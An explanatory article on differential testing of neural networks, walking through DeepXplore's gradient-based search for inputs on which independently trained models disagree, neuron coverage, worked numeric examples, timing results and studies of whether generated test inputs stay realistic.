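# Testing neural networks against each other: searching for inputs on which independently trained models disagree

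## Testing a neural network without labelled answers

Differential testing is a way to look for errors in trained neural networks without labelled answers. A tester runs two or more networks built for the same task, such as naming the object in a photograph, on the same input and treats a difference between their outputs as a sign that at least one of them is wrong. Networks that work well agree on most ordinary inputs, so the methods in this field search for inputs on which they disagree. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that alters existing images and files until the compared networks give different answers, and much later work builds on it.

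### The missing oracle

Every test needs a way to decide whether an output is correct. Software engineers call this an oracle, a term that Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace to work by William Howden in 1978. Some oracles are simple. Anyone can check that a sorting program has put its list in order, and a crash is wrong in any program. Other programs have a written specification that a tool can check the output against. Where none of this exists, a person has to judge each result.

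Neural networks mostly fall into this last group. A training procedure fits a network's internal numbers to examples, and people use networks for tasks whose rules no one could write down, such as telling a cat from a dog. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) calls the oracle problem particularly pernicious here, since such systems are built to answer questions whose answers are not already known. Testers usually rely instead on labels, the correct answers that people attach to inputs by hand. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018) describes labelling as very expensive, slow and prone to error. Even experts struggle to label some inputs. Pei and colleagues note that a security professional often cannot tell whether a program file is malicious without running it in an isolated environment and watching what it does, which is far too slow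 for a large collection.

Researchers are still looking for ways to reduce labelling. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies when a tester should stop. One network in the study made 1,196 mistakes on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, so a tester labelling images at random would find about one mistake for every eight labels. Labelling the images with the least certain outputs first uncovered 945 of the mistakes with 2,348 labels. A more cautious stopping rule found 99% of the mistakes, but only after people had labelled 60% of the images, because the network's output looked confident on the mistakes not found earlier.

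All of those mistakes were already in the test set, but the more serious gap is inputs that no test set contains. Developers commonly split their data at random into training and test sets, so anything missing from the data is also missing from the test set. If a condition occurs in one image out of 100,000, a random test set of 10,000 images has less than a 10% chance of including it. Pei and colleagues mention a Tesla on autopilot that hit a trailer because the system failed to distinguish its white side from a bright sky. They write that the company's test set did not include this combination, in which case more labels for the existing images would not have helped.

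### Differential testing of compilers

Testers of ordinary software met this difficulty first and dealt with it by writing the program twice. Barr and colleagues credit the idea to Davis and Weyuker, who called the second version a pseudo-oracle. It is produced independently, perhaps by another team or in another programming language. The tester runs both versions on the same input and compares their outputs.

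McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, made this kind of comparison routine at the computer maker Digital, using computer time to save human time. He tested C compilers, which translate source code in the language C into machine instructions. Several companies make C compilers, and all are supposed to follow the same published standard, so a second version to compare against already exists. A generator produced random C programs, each compiler translated them, and a test harness ran the results and recorded every case where the outputs differed. The harness then shortened each recorded program by repeatedly trying 23 simplifications, such as deleting a statement or changing a constant to 1, and keeping those that preserved the failure. A test of 500 to 600 lines typically shrank to a few lines, sometimes after 10,000 or more compilations.

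Two of McKeeman's observations about testing compilers also apply to neural networks. First, random strings of characters were nearly useless as tests because a compiler rejects them at its first stage. He had to build generators that produced legal and then realistic programs before deeper bugs appeared. Second, a difference between compilers did not always mean that one of them had a bug. The C standard leaves certain choices to the compiler, so two compilers may produce different results and both be right. This is still a problem. For *SmartOracle* (2026), a study of tools that compare JavaScript engines, the lead author had to sort 710 differences from one short testing session by hand.

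Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) reported the most thorough trial of the method in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their generator, Csmith, writes programs that avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour listed in the C standard, so each program has a single correct output. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. For example, one widely distributed version of the GCC compiler compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 incorrectly, making 1 the larger number.

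Yang and colleagues also reason that if two implementations of one specification give different outputs for a valid input, one of them must be faulty, and that with three or more, a tester can take a vote among their outputs. The first claim follows almost by definition if the input has exactly one correct output. Voting works only if independently built implementations rarely fail in the same way. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything correct. Comparing two programs is neither sound nor complete, because it accepts two identical wrong outputs and rejects a correct output whenever the other program errs.

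The assumption held up well for compilers. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program, which they attribute to the different internal forms into which compilers translate code. An earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson, however, had found many shared errors among separately written programs. Compilers that share components may also share bugs. Cuoq (2013), in *The problem with differential testing is that at least one of the…*, wrote a small program to look for a rounding effect and found that the C compilers GCC and Clang both mistranslated its central comparison in the same way. His copies of both compilers appeared to use LLVM to generate machine code, so he may have found the same bug twice.

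Neural networks resemble Cuoq's pair more than a tester would want. The three driving networks in Pei and colleagues' experiments are variants of one Nvidia design, and all three learned from the same set of recorded drives, so they share any gaps in those recordings. A tester also has only the image to go by when two image classifiers disagree, whereas a developer comparing C compilers can work out the right output from the C standard. McKeeman's team found that most of the bugs were in the comparison compilers rather than in Digital's own code.

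### What a classifier computes

A compiler tester generates programs more or less blindly. Networks allow a more directed search, and the reason lies in how they compute.

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Its input is a list of numbers. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the list contains 784 brightness values. The network outputs one number per class, called a class probability. These probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the class with the largest is the network's answer. If the output is 0.9 for "3" and 0.08 for "8", the network answers "3" with high confidence. A network can also assign 0.99 to a wrong class, so class probabilities are not always reliable estimates of the chance that an answer is correct.

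A neural network has layers of neurons between its input and output. Each neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. The smallest network that Pei and colleagues tested has 52 neurons and the largest has 94,059. They count a neuron as activated when its output exceeds a chosen threshold. This definition matters because their tool also searches for inputs that activate neurons that earlier tests did not activate.

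An input made up of n numbers can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. A classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class. A decision boundary is the border between two regions, where the two most probable classes have equal probability and a tiny change to the input can change the predicted class. Two networks trained separately for the same task will have boundaries in roughly, but not exactly, the same places. The points between one network's boundary and the other's are difference-inducing inputs, which are inputs on which the compared models give different outputs.

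### The gradient with respect to the input

To move from an ordinary image to such a point, a search needs a direction, which the gradient of an output with respect to the input provides. The gradient is a list with one entry per input number, and each entry is the rate at which the output changes as that number increases slightly while the others stay fixed. For a digit image, it shows whether brightening each of the 784 pixels makes "3" more or less probable, and how strongly.

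A network of one neuron is enough to show the arithmetic. Let it read two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and output the probability $p$ that the input is a car and not a face:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$$

Network A has weights $(2, -1)$ and bias $0$. At the input $(1, 1)$ the sum $z$ is 1 and $p$ is 0.73, so the answer is "car". The gradient of $p$ with respect to the input is

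$$\nabla_x\, p = p(1-p)\,(w_1, w_2) \approx (0.39,\ -0.20)$$

Raising $x_1$ makes "car" more probable, and raising $x_2$ makes it less probable. The probability falls fastest when we step against the gradient, which means lowering $x_1$ by two units for every unit added to $x_2$. Network B, with weights $(1, 1)$ and bias $-1$, also gives 0.73 at $(1, 1)$, so the two networks agree there. Stepping against A's gradient to $(0.4, 1.3)$ lowers A's probability to 0.38, which changes its answer to "face". B's probability falls only to 0.67, so its answer is still "car" and the two networks now disagree.

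Training uses a gradient too, and the two are easy to confuse. Training adjusts the weights so as to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the labels. With the loss most commonly used for this kind of network, and with $y$ equal to 1 for a car and 0 for a face, the gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_w\, \text{loss} = (p - y)\,(x_1, x_2)$$

This kind of training step adjusts the weights for a fixed input, whereas the search adjusts the input and leaves the weights fixed, as Pei and colleagues point out. The important difference for testing is that the training step requires the correct answer, $y$. The gradient of $p$ with respect to the input does not contain $y$, so a tester can compute it for an unlabelled image. In a network with many layers, standard software quickly computes this gradient by applying the chain rule layer by layer,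 backwards from the output. The calculation requires access to the weights, which testers call white-box access.

### Adversarial examples

The same gradient is also used for an older and better-known purpose, making adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly, usually so slightly that a person sees no change, to make a single model give a wrong answer. Calling the new answer wrong relies on the assumption that such a small change leaves the correct label the same. If the original picture showed a panda and the altered one looks the same, any answer other than "panda" counts as a mistake.

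The assumption serves as the test oracle, and it limits the method to tiny changes. Pei and colleagues note that once a change is visible, someone has to check that the picture's label still holds. A difference-inducing input does not need to keep the original's label, because the models are compared with each other on the same altered input. In one example, DeepXplore visibly darkened a road scene, and a driving network that had correctly steered left in the original steered right, into the guardrail.

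*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes two criteria, which it calls single-model and multi-model testing. In single-model testing, an input reveals a fault if the model's answer changes from the one it gave on the original, while in multi-model testing it reveals a fault if two models answer differently. An altered image that fools one network and leaves another unaffected meets both criteria. One that fools both networks in the same way is still an adversarial example, but comparing their answers would not reveal it. The single-model criterion can also mislead, since it counts a model as having failed when it was wrong about the original and right about the altered version.

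Without the original label, a tester who has moved the input to $(0.4, 1.3)$ knows only that A answers "face" and B answers "car". A tester who made an adversarial example would also know, if the assumption holds, which model erred and what it should have answered. If the point represents a real picture with one correct answer, at least one of the two models is wrong, and with more than two classes both may be. If the search has produced a smear that is neither a car nor a face, there may be no error to find.

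## The joint objective and the gradient search

DeepXplore turns the hunt for a disagreement into the search for an input that makes a single number, the joint objective, as large as possible. One part of this number grows as the compared models move apart in their answers. The other part grows with the output of a neuron that earlier tests left inactive. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, list the method as a "dual-objective search". For an input $x$, the joint objective is

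$$\text{obj}(x) = \Big(\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]\Big) \;+\; \lambda_2\, f_n(x)$$

Here $c$ is the class that all the models predict for the original input, and $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that model $k$ assigns to that class. $F_j$ is the one model that the search pushes toward a different class, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of the inactive neuron $n$. The tester chooses the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ beforehand.

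### The algorithm step by step

Pei and colleagues set out the search as Algorithm 1. In words, it runs as follows.

1. Take the next seed input, an existing and usually unlabelled input from which the search starts. All the models should agree on it, and their common answer becomes $c$. After the last seed, begin again with the first.
2. Pick one of the models at random as $F_j$.
3. Pick a neuron $n$ that no saved test has activated so far, and compute the joint objective at the current $x$.
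4. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to $x$.
5. Adjust the gradient so that the next input still obeys the tester's rules, for instance that pixel values lie between 0 and 255.
6. Replace $x$ with $x + s \cdot \text{grad}$, where $s$ is the step size.
7. Run all the models on the new $x$. If $F_j$ gives a different answer from the others, save $x$ as a test and record which neurons it activates. If not, return to step 3 with the same seed and the same $F_j$.
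8. Stop if the saved tests have reached the neuron coverage that the tester asked for. Otherwise return to step 1.

The label $c$ is the answer the models agree on for the seed, so no person has to supply it. The search runs the same way if all the models are wrong about the seed, in which case pushing $F_j$ away from $c$ may push it towards the right answer. A seed on which the models already disagree is itself a difference-inducing input and needs no search.

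The rule in step 5 acts on the gradient because the seed already satisfies the constraints. Every later input will also satisfy them as long as each step preserves them.

As printed, the algorithm doesn't limit how many steps it takes on one seed. If two models were identical, it would loop through steps 3 to 7 forever, so a tester has to add a timeout.

### The disagreement term

Suppose three models all classify a photograph as "car", with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, and the algorithm picks the third as $F_j$. With $\lambda_1$ at 1, the disagreement term is 0.90 + 0.80 − 0.85, or 0.85. If the third model's probability drops to 0.30 and the other two don't change, the term rises to 1.40. Its upper limit with three models is 2, which it would reach if the first two gave "car" a probability of 1 and the third gave it 0.

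The term lowers $F_j$'s probability for $c$ without specifying a target class. The search stops when a model's prediction changes, whatever the value of the objective. With two classes, $F_j$'s prediction changes once its probability for $c$ falls below 0.5. With ten classes, the prediction may change at 0.49 if one other class has nearly all the remaining probability, or still be $c$ at 0.15 if the remainder is spread evenly over the other nine.

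Nothing in the objective keeps $x$ close to the seed, unlike in methods for making adversarial examples. An early one, as Huang and colleagues describe it, looks for the smallest change to an image that produces a chosen wrong class. Their survey lists a distance measure for DeepXplore, the sum of the absolute changes to all the input numbers, but Pei and colleagues use this sum to measure how varied the finished tests are, not to guide the search. How far an input drifts from its seed depends on the constraints, the size of the steps and how soon the models disagree.

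### A worked example

Two very small models are enough to follow the search by hand. Each reads the same pair of numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs the probability that the input is a car and not a face:

$$F_1 = \sigma(2x_1 - 1), \qquad F_2 = \sigma(2x_2 - 1), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Let the seed be $(1, 1)$ and let $F_2$ be the model that the search pushes away. Set $\lambda_1$ to 1, $\lambda_2$ to 0 and $s$ to 1, and leave out the constraints. The objective is then simply $F_1 - F_2$, and its gradient is

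$$\big(2F_1(1-F_1),\; -2F_2(1-F_2)\big)$$

Both models output 0.731 at the seed, so both classify it as "car" and the objective is 0. The gradient there is $(0.393, -0.393)$. Adding it to the seed gives the next input, where the search must recompute the gradient.

| Steps taken | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $F_1$ | $F_2$ | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.731 | 0.731 | car, car |
| 1 | 1.393 | 0.607 | 0.856 | 0.553 | car, car |
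| 2 | 1.639 | 0.112 | 0.907 | 0.315 | car, face |

After two steps, the input has crossed $F_2$'s decision boundary at $x_2 = 0.5$, and the search stops. The first model classifies the input as "car" with probability 0.907, and the second classifies it as "face" with probability 0.685.

As before, the outputs do not show which model is right. The first model's higher confidence is not evidence that it is right, because the search was designed to raise it. If the algorithm had picked $F_1$ in step 2, the same arithmetic would have led to $(0.112, 1.639)$, with $F_1$ predicting "face" and $F_2$ predicting "car".

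### Pushing one model and holding the others

The weight $\lambda_1$ sets how strongly the search favors lowering $F_j$'s output over keeping the other models' outputs high. In the worked example, these two aims never conflict because each model depends on a different input number. $F_2$ changes its answer after one step when $\lambda_1$ is raised to 2, and after three steps when it is lowered to 0.5. $F_1$'s output at each step is the same in every case.

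Real image classifiers all depend on the same pixels, so a change that lowers one model's probability usually changes the others' too. The one-neuron networks A and B, used earlier to explain gradients, illustrate this. Both output 0.73 for "car" at $(1, 1)$. The next table lists their outputs after one step of size 1 in a direction that lowers A's output.

| $\lambda_1$ | A | B | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
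| 1 | 0.55 | 0.77 | car, car |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.73 | face, car |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | face, car |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.46 | face, face |

With $\lambda_1$ at 1, B becomes more confident but A has not yet changed its answer. At 2, the term that lowers A's confidence and the term that raises B's cancel out in their effect on B, so B's confidence stays the same. At 8, the search lowers A's confidence so strongly that B also crosses its decision boundary, and the two networks agree again. A large $\lambda_1$ therefore changes $F_j$'s answer sooner but risks changing the other models' answers too.

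With three models and $\lambda_1$ set to 1, the objective can rise even when the models disagree no more than before. If a change to the image raises all three probabilities for $c$ by the same amount, the objective adds that amount twice, for the two held models, and subtracts it only once, for $F_j$. Setting $\lambda_1$ to 2 cancels this effect exactly. Pei and colleagues always compared three models in their main experiments, and they set $\lambda_1$ to 2 for the networks that detect malicious PDF files and 1 for everything else.

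### Neuron coverage

The second part of the objective concerns neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. If $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the set of test inputs and $t$ the threshold, then

$$\text{NCov}(T) = \frac{\big|\{\,n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \ \text{for at least one}\ x \in T\,\}\big|}{|N|}$$

Pei and colleagues illustrate neuron coverage with a toy network of eight neurons that classifies images as cars or faces. A picture of a red car activates five of the neurons at a threshold of 0, so this one test has a coverage of 5/8.

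The formula printed in the paper differs from the one above. It has "for all" inputs in $T$, but according to the paper's own text it should have "for at least one". The two versions give the same result for a single picture, so the 5/8 example does not reveal the error. Suppose a second picture, of a face, activates four of the eight neurons, including two that the car also activated. Together the pictures activate seven different neurons, so coverage rises to 7/8. Under the printed formula, only the two shared neurons would count, and coverage would fall to 2/8. Adding tests could then never raise coverage, which would defeat the purpose of measuring it.

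In some networks, the inner layers produce values in a very different range from the last layer, which makes a common threshold meaningless. For these networks, Pei and colleagues first rescale each layer's outputs so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Whether a neuron counts as activated then depends on the other outputs in its layer as well as its own. The neuron with the largest output in each layer always counts as activated, however small that output was before rescaling.

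A higher threshold $t$ makes neurons harder to activate, which lowers the coverage of a given set of tests. Pei and colleagues set $t$ to 0 when counting disagreements but to 0.25 or 0.75 in some coverage measurements, so coverage figures from different experiments are not directly comparable.

### The coverage term

Coverage changes only when a neuron crosses the threshold, so it has no useful gradient. The objective therefore uses the output of one inactive neuron, $f_n(x)$, which changes smoothly in most places. Pei and colleagues note that the search could try to activate several neurons together, but they chose one at a time to keep the algorithm simple. The algorithm picks the neuron again at every step, so the gradient of the coverage term keeps changing direction during the search.

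The weight $\lambda_2$ balances this push against the disagreement term. Suppose the worked example also has a neuron that outputs $x_1 + x_2$ and counts as activated above 3. At the seed it outputs 2. Its gradient is $(1, 1)$, so the coverage term pushes both $x_1$ and $x_2$ up, whereas the disagreement term pushes $x_2$ down.

With $\lambda_2$ at 0.1, $F_2$ drops to 0.602 after one step and to 0.415 after two, so the search still takes two steps to find a disagreement. The neuron reaches only 2.2 and stays inactive. With $\lambda_2$ at 1, the first step lifts the neuron to 4 and activates it, but also raises $F_2$ to 0.90, and both models are more certain of "car" than they were at the start. A tester who gives coverage a high weight will therefore tend to find fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues accept this trade-off because they expect the remaining disagreements to be more varied,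 but that expectation needs separate evidence.

The coverage term also has no effect at some steps. Many neurons output zero when their sum is negative, and small changes to an input that gives a negative sum leave the output at zero. The gradient of $f_n$ is then zero, so the coverage term does not move the input at that step, whatever the value of $\lambda_2$. The term does have an effect if the neuron already responds to the current input. This is possible because the algorithm only tracks neurons that saved tests have activated, and the current input is not yet a saved test.

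### The step size

The gradient is reliable only near the current input. A small $s$ keeps each step within that range, but the search then needs more steps. In the worked example, reducing $s$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the number of steps from two to eleven.

Large steps carry the opposite risk. With $s$ at 10, one step takes the example from $(1, 1)$ to about $(4.9, -2.9)$. The models disagree there, but the input is far from the seed and far beyond the boundary it had to cross. In other cases, a large step can jump over a narrow region of disagreement. Pei and colleagues also warn that the search may swing back and forth around a local optimum, a point where the objective is larger than anywhere nearby but not necessarily the largest overall.

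The right step size depends on how the input numbers are scaled and how sharply the models' outputs change with the input, so a tester has to find it by trial. Pei and colleagues used a step size of 10 for all the image models and 0.1 for the PDF detectors in their main experiments.

### Steering angles

A driving network outputs a steering angle, which is a single continuous number. It has no classes, so there is no $c$ and no class probability to put into the objective. Pei and colleagues tested three driving networks but wrote the objective only for class probabilities. The natural adaptation replaces each probability with the angle itself:

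$$\text{obj}_{\text{steering}}(x) = \sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x) \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x) \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

If positive angles mean steering right, raising this objective pushes the other networks to steer right and $F_j$ to steer left. To also find cases where $F_j$ steers right and the others steer left, a tester has to reverse the signs of the angle terms. The gradient search works as before because an angle, like a probability, has a gradient with respect to the pixels.

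The stopping test is harder to apply to driving networks, which output an angle rather than a class. Two of them will almost never output exactly the same angle. Pei and colleagues report accuracy for these networks as one minus the mean squared error, and the three networks score between 99.91% and 99.96%. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02 to 0.03 in the dataset's unit of angle. Unless the networks all erred in the same way, their angles would differ slightly even on ordinary frames, and a test for any difference would count nearly every seed as a disagreement.

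The test therefore needs a minimum gap or some other rule, such as steering in opposite directions. Pei and colleagues illustrate the idea with one car turning left while others turn right, which suggests that opposite directions count. But neither the original paper nor the shorter 2019 version gives a rule for angles. The team's released code must contain one, because the search could not stop without it. The papers count disagreements among the driving networks without stating how large a difference had to be to qualify.

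### How long the search takes

Pei and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop with a graphics processor and measured the time until the search found its first disagreement. They chose this measure because the first disagreement for a seed is usually much harder to find than later ones. The next table shows the average time in seconds over ten runs for different step sizes.

| Models | $s$ = 0.01 | $s$ = 0.1 | $s$ = 1 | $s$ = 10 | $s$ = 100 |
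|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 9.3 | 4.78 | 1.7 | 1.06 | 6.66 |
| Steering | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| PDF malware | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Android malware | 7.65 | 7.65 | 7.65 | 7.65 | 7.65 |

For the photograph classifiers, a step size that is too small or too large slows the search. The search takes about nine times as long at 0.01 as at 10, and it slows down again at 100. The step size makes little difference for the driving networks. It has no effect for the Android detectors, because their input features are either absent or present and the search can only switch a feature on.

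Changing $\lambda_1$ between 0.5 and 3 had a modest effect in most cases. The best value was 3 for digits, 2 for photographs, steering and PDF files, and 1 for Android apps. The largest relative gain was for the PDF detectors, where the time fell from 0.12 seconds at $\lambda_1 = 1$ to 0.05 seconds at $\lambda_1 = 2$.

Of the four values of $\lambda_2$ tried (0.5, 1, 2 and 3), the smallest was the fastest for all five kinds of model, and Pei and colleagues describe it as tending to be optimal. This result is less informative than it sounds, because they measured only the time to the first disagreement, so any effort spent on activating neurons counted only as delay. A value below 0.5 might have been faster still, and in their main experiments they used 0.1 for all but the Android detectors.

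The paper's summary gives an average of one error-revealing input within one second, but some models took longer to produce a first disagreement. Under all of these settings, the Android detectors took at least 5.8 seconds and the photograph classifiers at least 1.06.

Pei and colleagues also measured how long the algorithm takes to reach its stopping point in step 8. With full neuron coverage as the goal, the search took about 7 seconds and 9 seeds for the digit classifiers, roughly 44 seconds and 35 seeds for the photograph classifiers, and between 153 and 196 seconds for the Android detectors. For the digit, photograph and driving networks, however, "full" coverage leaves out the fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. They excluded these layers because some of the neurons in them are very hard to activate.

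These times are short because the search doesn't train any models. Pei and colleagues report that for large photograph classifiers such as VGG-16, computing the outputs and gradients takes around 120 milliseconds per image on a single graphics processor, whereas training such a network can take up to seven days on the same hardware. Each extra model in the comparison adds more outputs and gradients to compute at every step, and the tester needs the weights of all the models, not only the one under test.

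### Nearly identical models

The search depends on the models being different, and Pei and colleagues tested how much difference it needs. They trained LeNet-1, the smallest of their digit classifiers, on 60,000 images for ten epochs, or passes through the training data. They then made variants that differed from this network in one respect and counted the steps to the first disagreement, averaging the count over 100 seeds. The search stopped after 1,000 steps if it had found none. One set of variants differed in the number of filters per layer. A filter is a group of weights that the network applies at every position of the image.

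| What differs | Size of the difference and average number of steps |
|---|---|
| Number of training images | 1: timeout; 100: 616; 1,000: 504; 10,000: 257 |
| Filters per layer | 1: 70; 2: 54; 3: 33; 4: 19 |
| Training epochs | 5: 454; 10: 434; 20: 349; 40: 210 |

When the training sets of two networks differed by a single image, the search found no input on which the networks disagreed. Even with a difference of 10,000 images, a sixth of the training set, it needed about 257 steps to find one. Changing the architecture had a much stronger effect. A difference of one filter per layer reduced the number of steps to 70, although this is not a small change for a network of only 52 neurons.

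The search is slow to separate similar models because of the objective itself. With two models and $\lambda_1$ at 1, the disagreement term is the difference between their probabilities for $c$. If the models are nearly the same, this difference stays close to zero wherever the search goes, and so does its gradient. The steps then become very short or follow the coverage term, which is unrelated to where the models disagree. The region between the two decision boundaries is also thinner, so a step can easily pass over it.

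Pei and colleagues conclude that the method works well even when the networks differ only slightly, since the search failed completely only for the variant that differed by one image. They add that the networks people use in practice tend to differ substantially. Their three photograph classifiers only partly fit this description, because two of them, VGG-16 and VGG-19, come from the same family.

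A timeout is only weak evidence that the models are correct. Pei and colleagues acknowledge in the shorter version of their paper that the search is local and cannot guarantee that no errors exist. It follows one path from each seed and may miss a disagreement in another direction.

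## Keeping generated inputs realistic

A disagreement between two models is evidence of an error only if the input is valid, meaning that it belongs to the kind of data the model should handle. Very few of the inputs a network can read are valid. For example, an MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, which allows about $10^{1888}$ images, and almost all of them look like static. Meaningful images make up a tiny part of the input space, and a search may leave that part. Riccio and Tonella (2022) describe this difficulty as the semantic manifold problem in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*.

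Conventional programs often check for invalid input and return an error. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, point out that a neural network usually has no such check and no output that means "error". An animal classifier given a picture of a car will output an animal label. Two models can therefore still disagree on an image of a digit after the search has altered it so much that no one could read it.

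### Why a free search produces noise

An unconstrained step can change every pixel by a different amount. In a network of one neuron, the gradient is a multiple of the weights, so each step adds a faint copy of them to the image. This copy tends to look like speckle because ordinary training does not force neighbouring pixels to have similar weights. In deeper networks the pattern changes at every step, but the joint objective still does not favour changes that a camera could record, such as shadows, over speckle. Limiting pixel values to between 0 and 255 does not prevent speckle, because static also obeys that limit.

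Small steps offer only partial protection, since their effects add up. Riccio and Tonella recommend capping the total distance from the seed, so that the tool stops altering the image once it reaches the limit. DeepXplore has no such cap and instead restricts the kind of change the search may make.

### DeepXplore's rules for images

Pei and colleagues considered enforcing their constraints with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for constrained optimization, but found that the method did not suit most of the constraints. They instead wrote simple rules for adjusting the gradient. The three rules for images imitate changes in lighting, an object blocking part of the camera's view, and dirt on the lens.

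The lighting rule adds the same amount to every pixel. Let $G$ be the gradient of the objective and let $b$ be the amount added to each of the $n$ pixels. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\,\text{obj}}{db} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i = n \cdot \text{mean}(G)$$

If the mean is positive, brightening the whole image raises the objective, and if it is negative, darkening does. The search therefore needs only the sign of the mean to choose its direction:

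$$x_{\text{new}} = x + s \cdot \text{sign}(\text{mean}(G)) \cdot (1, 1, \ldots, 1)$$

This reduces a search over 784 numbers to a search over one. If brightness changes in whole levels, a seed has at most 510 altered versions, one for each nonzero shift from −255 to 255. The restriction also excludes many disagreements. For example, the lighting rule cannot darken the left half of a picture and brighten the right half, though two models might disagree on the result. Apart from one set of illustrations, Pei and colleagues used only the lighting rule in their experiments on digits, photographs and driving scenes, so those results concern disagreements about brighter or darker versions of existing images.

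Even this rule can ruin an image. A pixel that has reached 255 cannot get brighter, so further brightening removes the contrast between it and its neighbours. 26 brightening steps of size 10 would turn any image completely white. Riccio and Tonella found that the rule had made some seeds almost entirely white or black.

The occlusion rule applies the gradient only inside one small rectangle, whose position the search may choose. The pixels inside can still change independently of each other, so the rectangle may fill with speckle.

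The rule for dirt uses several tiny squares. If the average gradient in a square is positive, the tool sets that part of the gradient to zero, because the square may only get darker. As Pei and colleagues describe it, the tool checks only the average, so a few pixels in a darkening square could still get brighter.

### Rules for malware

Pei and colleagues represent each Android app as a list of 545,333 features. Some come from the app's code and others from its manifest, a file that declares information such as the permissions the app requests. DeepXplore may only add features, and only those from the manifest. It switches on the manifest features whose gradient entries are positive. In one example, adding three features, including a Bluetooth feature and an activity named "SmartAlertTerms", made a detector classify a malicious app as benign.

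Besides keeping the file readable, the rule is meant to preserve the label, meaning that an altered input still has the same correct answer as its seed. The code stays the same and the app loses no permission it needs, so a malicious app should still do the same harm after the change. Label preservation is valuable for malware, which is hard to label by hand. There is no comparable argument for the image rules, because a large enough rectangle or brightness change can hide what the picture shows.

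For PDF files, Pei and colleagues adopted limits on each feature from earlier work on evading malware detectors. They wanted an ordinary PDF viewer to still be able to open the altered file.

### Scoring validity with a variational autoencoder

Dola and colleagues measured how often such rules fail. They needed a way to judge thousands of images without people, and used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to compress and rebuild images. The encoder turns an image into a short code in a latent space, the compact set of codes from which a generative model produces images. The decoder then turns the code back into an image. In the version that Dola and colleagues used, the decoder outputs a probability distribution over images, and the score is the probability that this distribution gives to the original:

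$$\text{score}(x) = p(x \mid \hat{\mu}, \hat{\sigma})$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the centre and spread that the decoder outputs. The autoencoder is trained on the same images as the network under test. It reconstructs images similar to its training data well, which gives them a high score, and reconstructs other images badly.

The score needs a threshold that separates valid from invalid images. For MNIST, Dola and colleagues used ordinary test digits as valid images and same-sized pictures of clothing as invalid ones, then chose the threshold that best separated the two sets. It misclassified fewer than 2% of the images in either set. For SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, they used small photographs of animals and vehicles as the invalid images, and the error rates were higher, at 2.4% and 6.2%. But telling a digit from a shirt is much easier than telling a usable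 dark digit from a ruined one, so these error rates do not show how well the threshold works on generated tests.

They applied the method to DeepXplore and two other tools. DLFuzz adds faint noise to an image until a single network classifies it differently, and DeepConcolic combines actual runs of a network with symbolic reasoning about its neurons. On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid, but the share varied widely. The next table shows the share of invalid tests for the four digit classifiers.

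| Tool and rule | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, lighting | 94% | under 1% | 63% | under 1% |
| DeepXplore, one rectangle | over 90% | over 90% | over 90% | over 90% |
| DeepXplore, dark patches | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| DLFuzz | 36–46% | 36–46% | 36–46% | under 1% |
| DeepConcolic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The dark patches probably do so well because MNIST digits are light strokes on a black background. Darkening a black area changes nothing, so a patch has an effect only where it covers a stroke. On house numbers, which have coloured backgrounds, the dark patches and the rectangle both produced more invalid tests on average than the lighting rule. The network matters too, since almost all the tests the lighting rule produced for LeNet-1 were invalid, compared with almost none for LeNet-4.

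Dola and colleagues repeated the measurement with PixelCNN++, a different kind of generative model that computes an image's probability directly. PixelCNN++ rejected every digit that DLFuzz generated, but fewer of DeepXplore's tests than the autoencoder had. The 42% share therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as on the three tools.

### Invalid tests and neuron coverage

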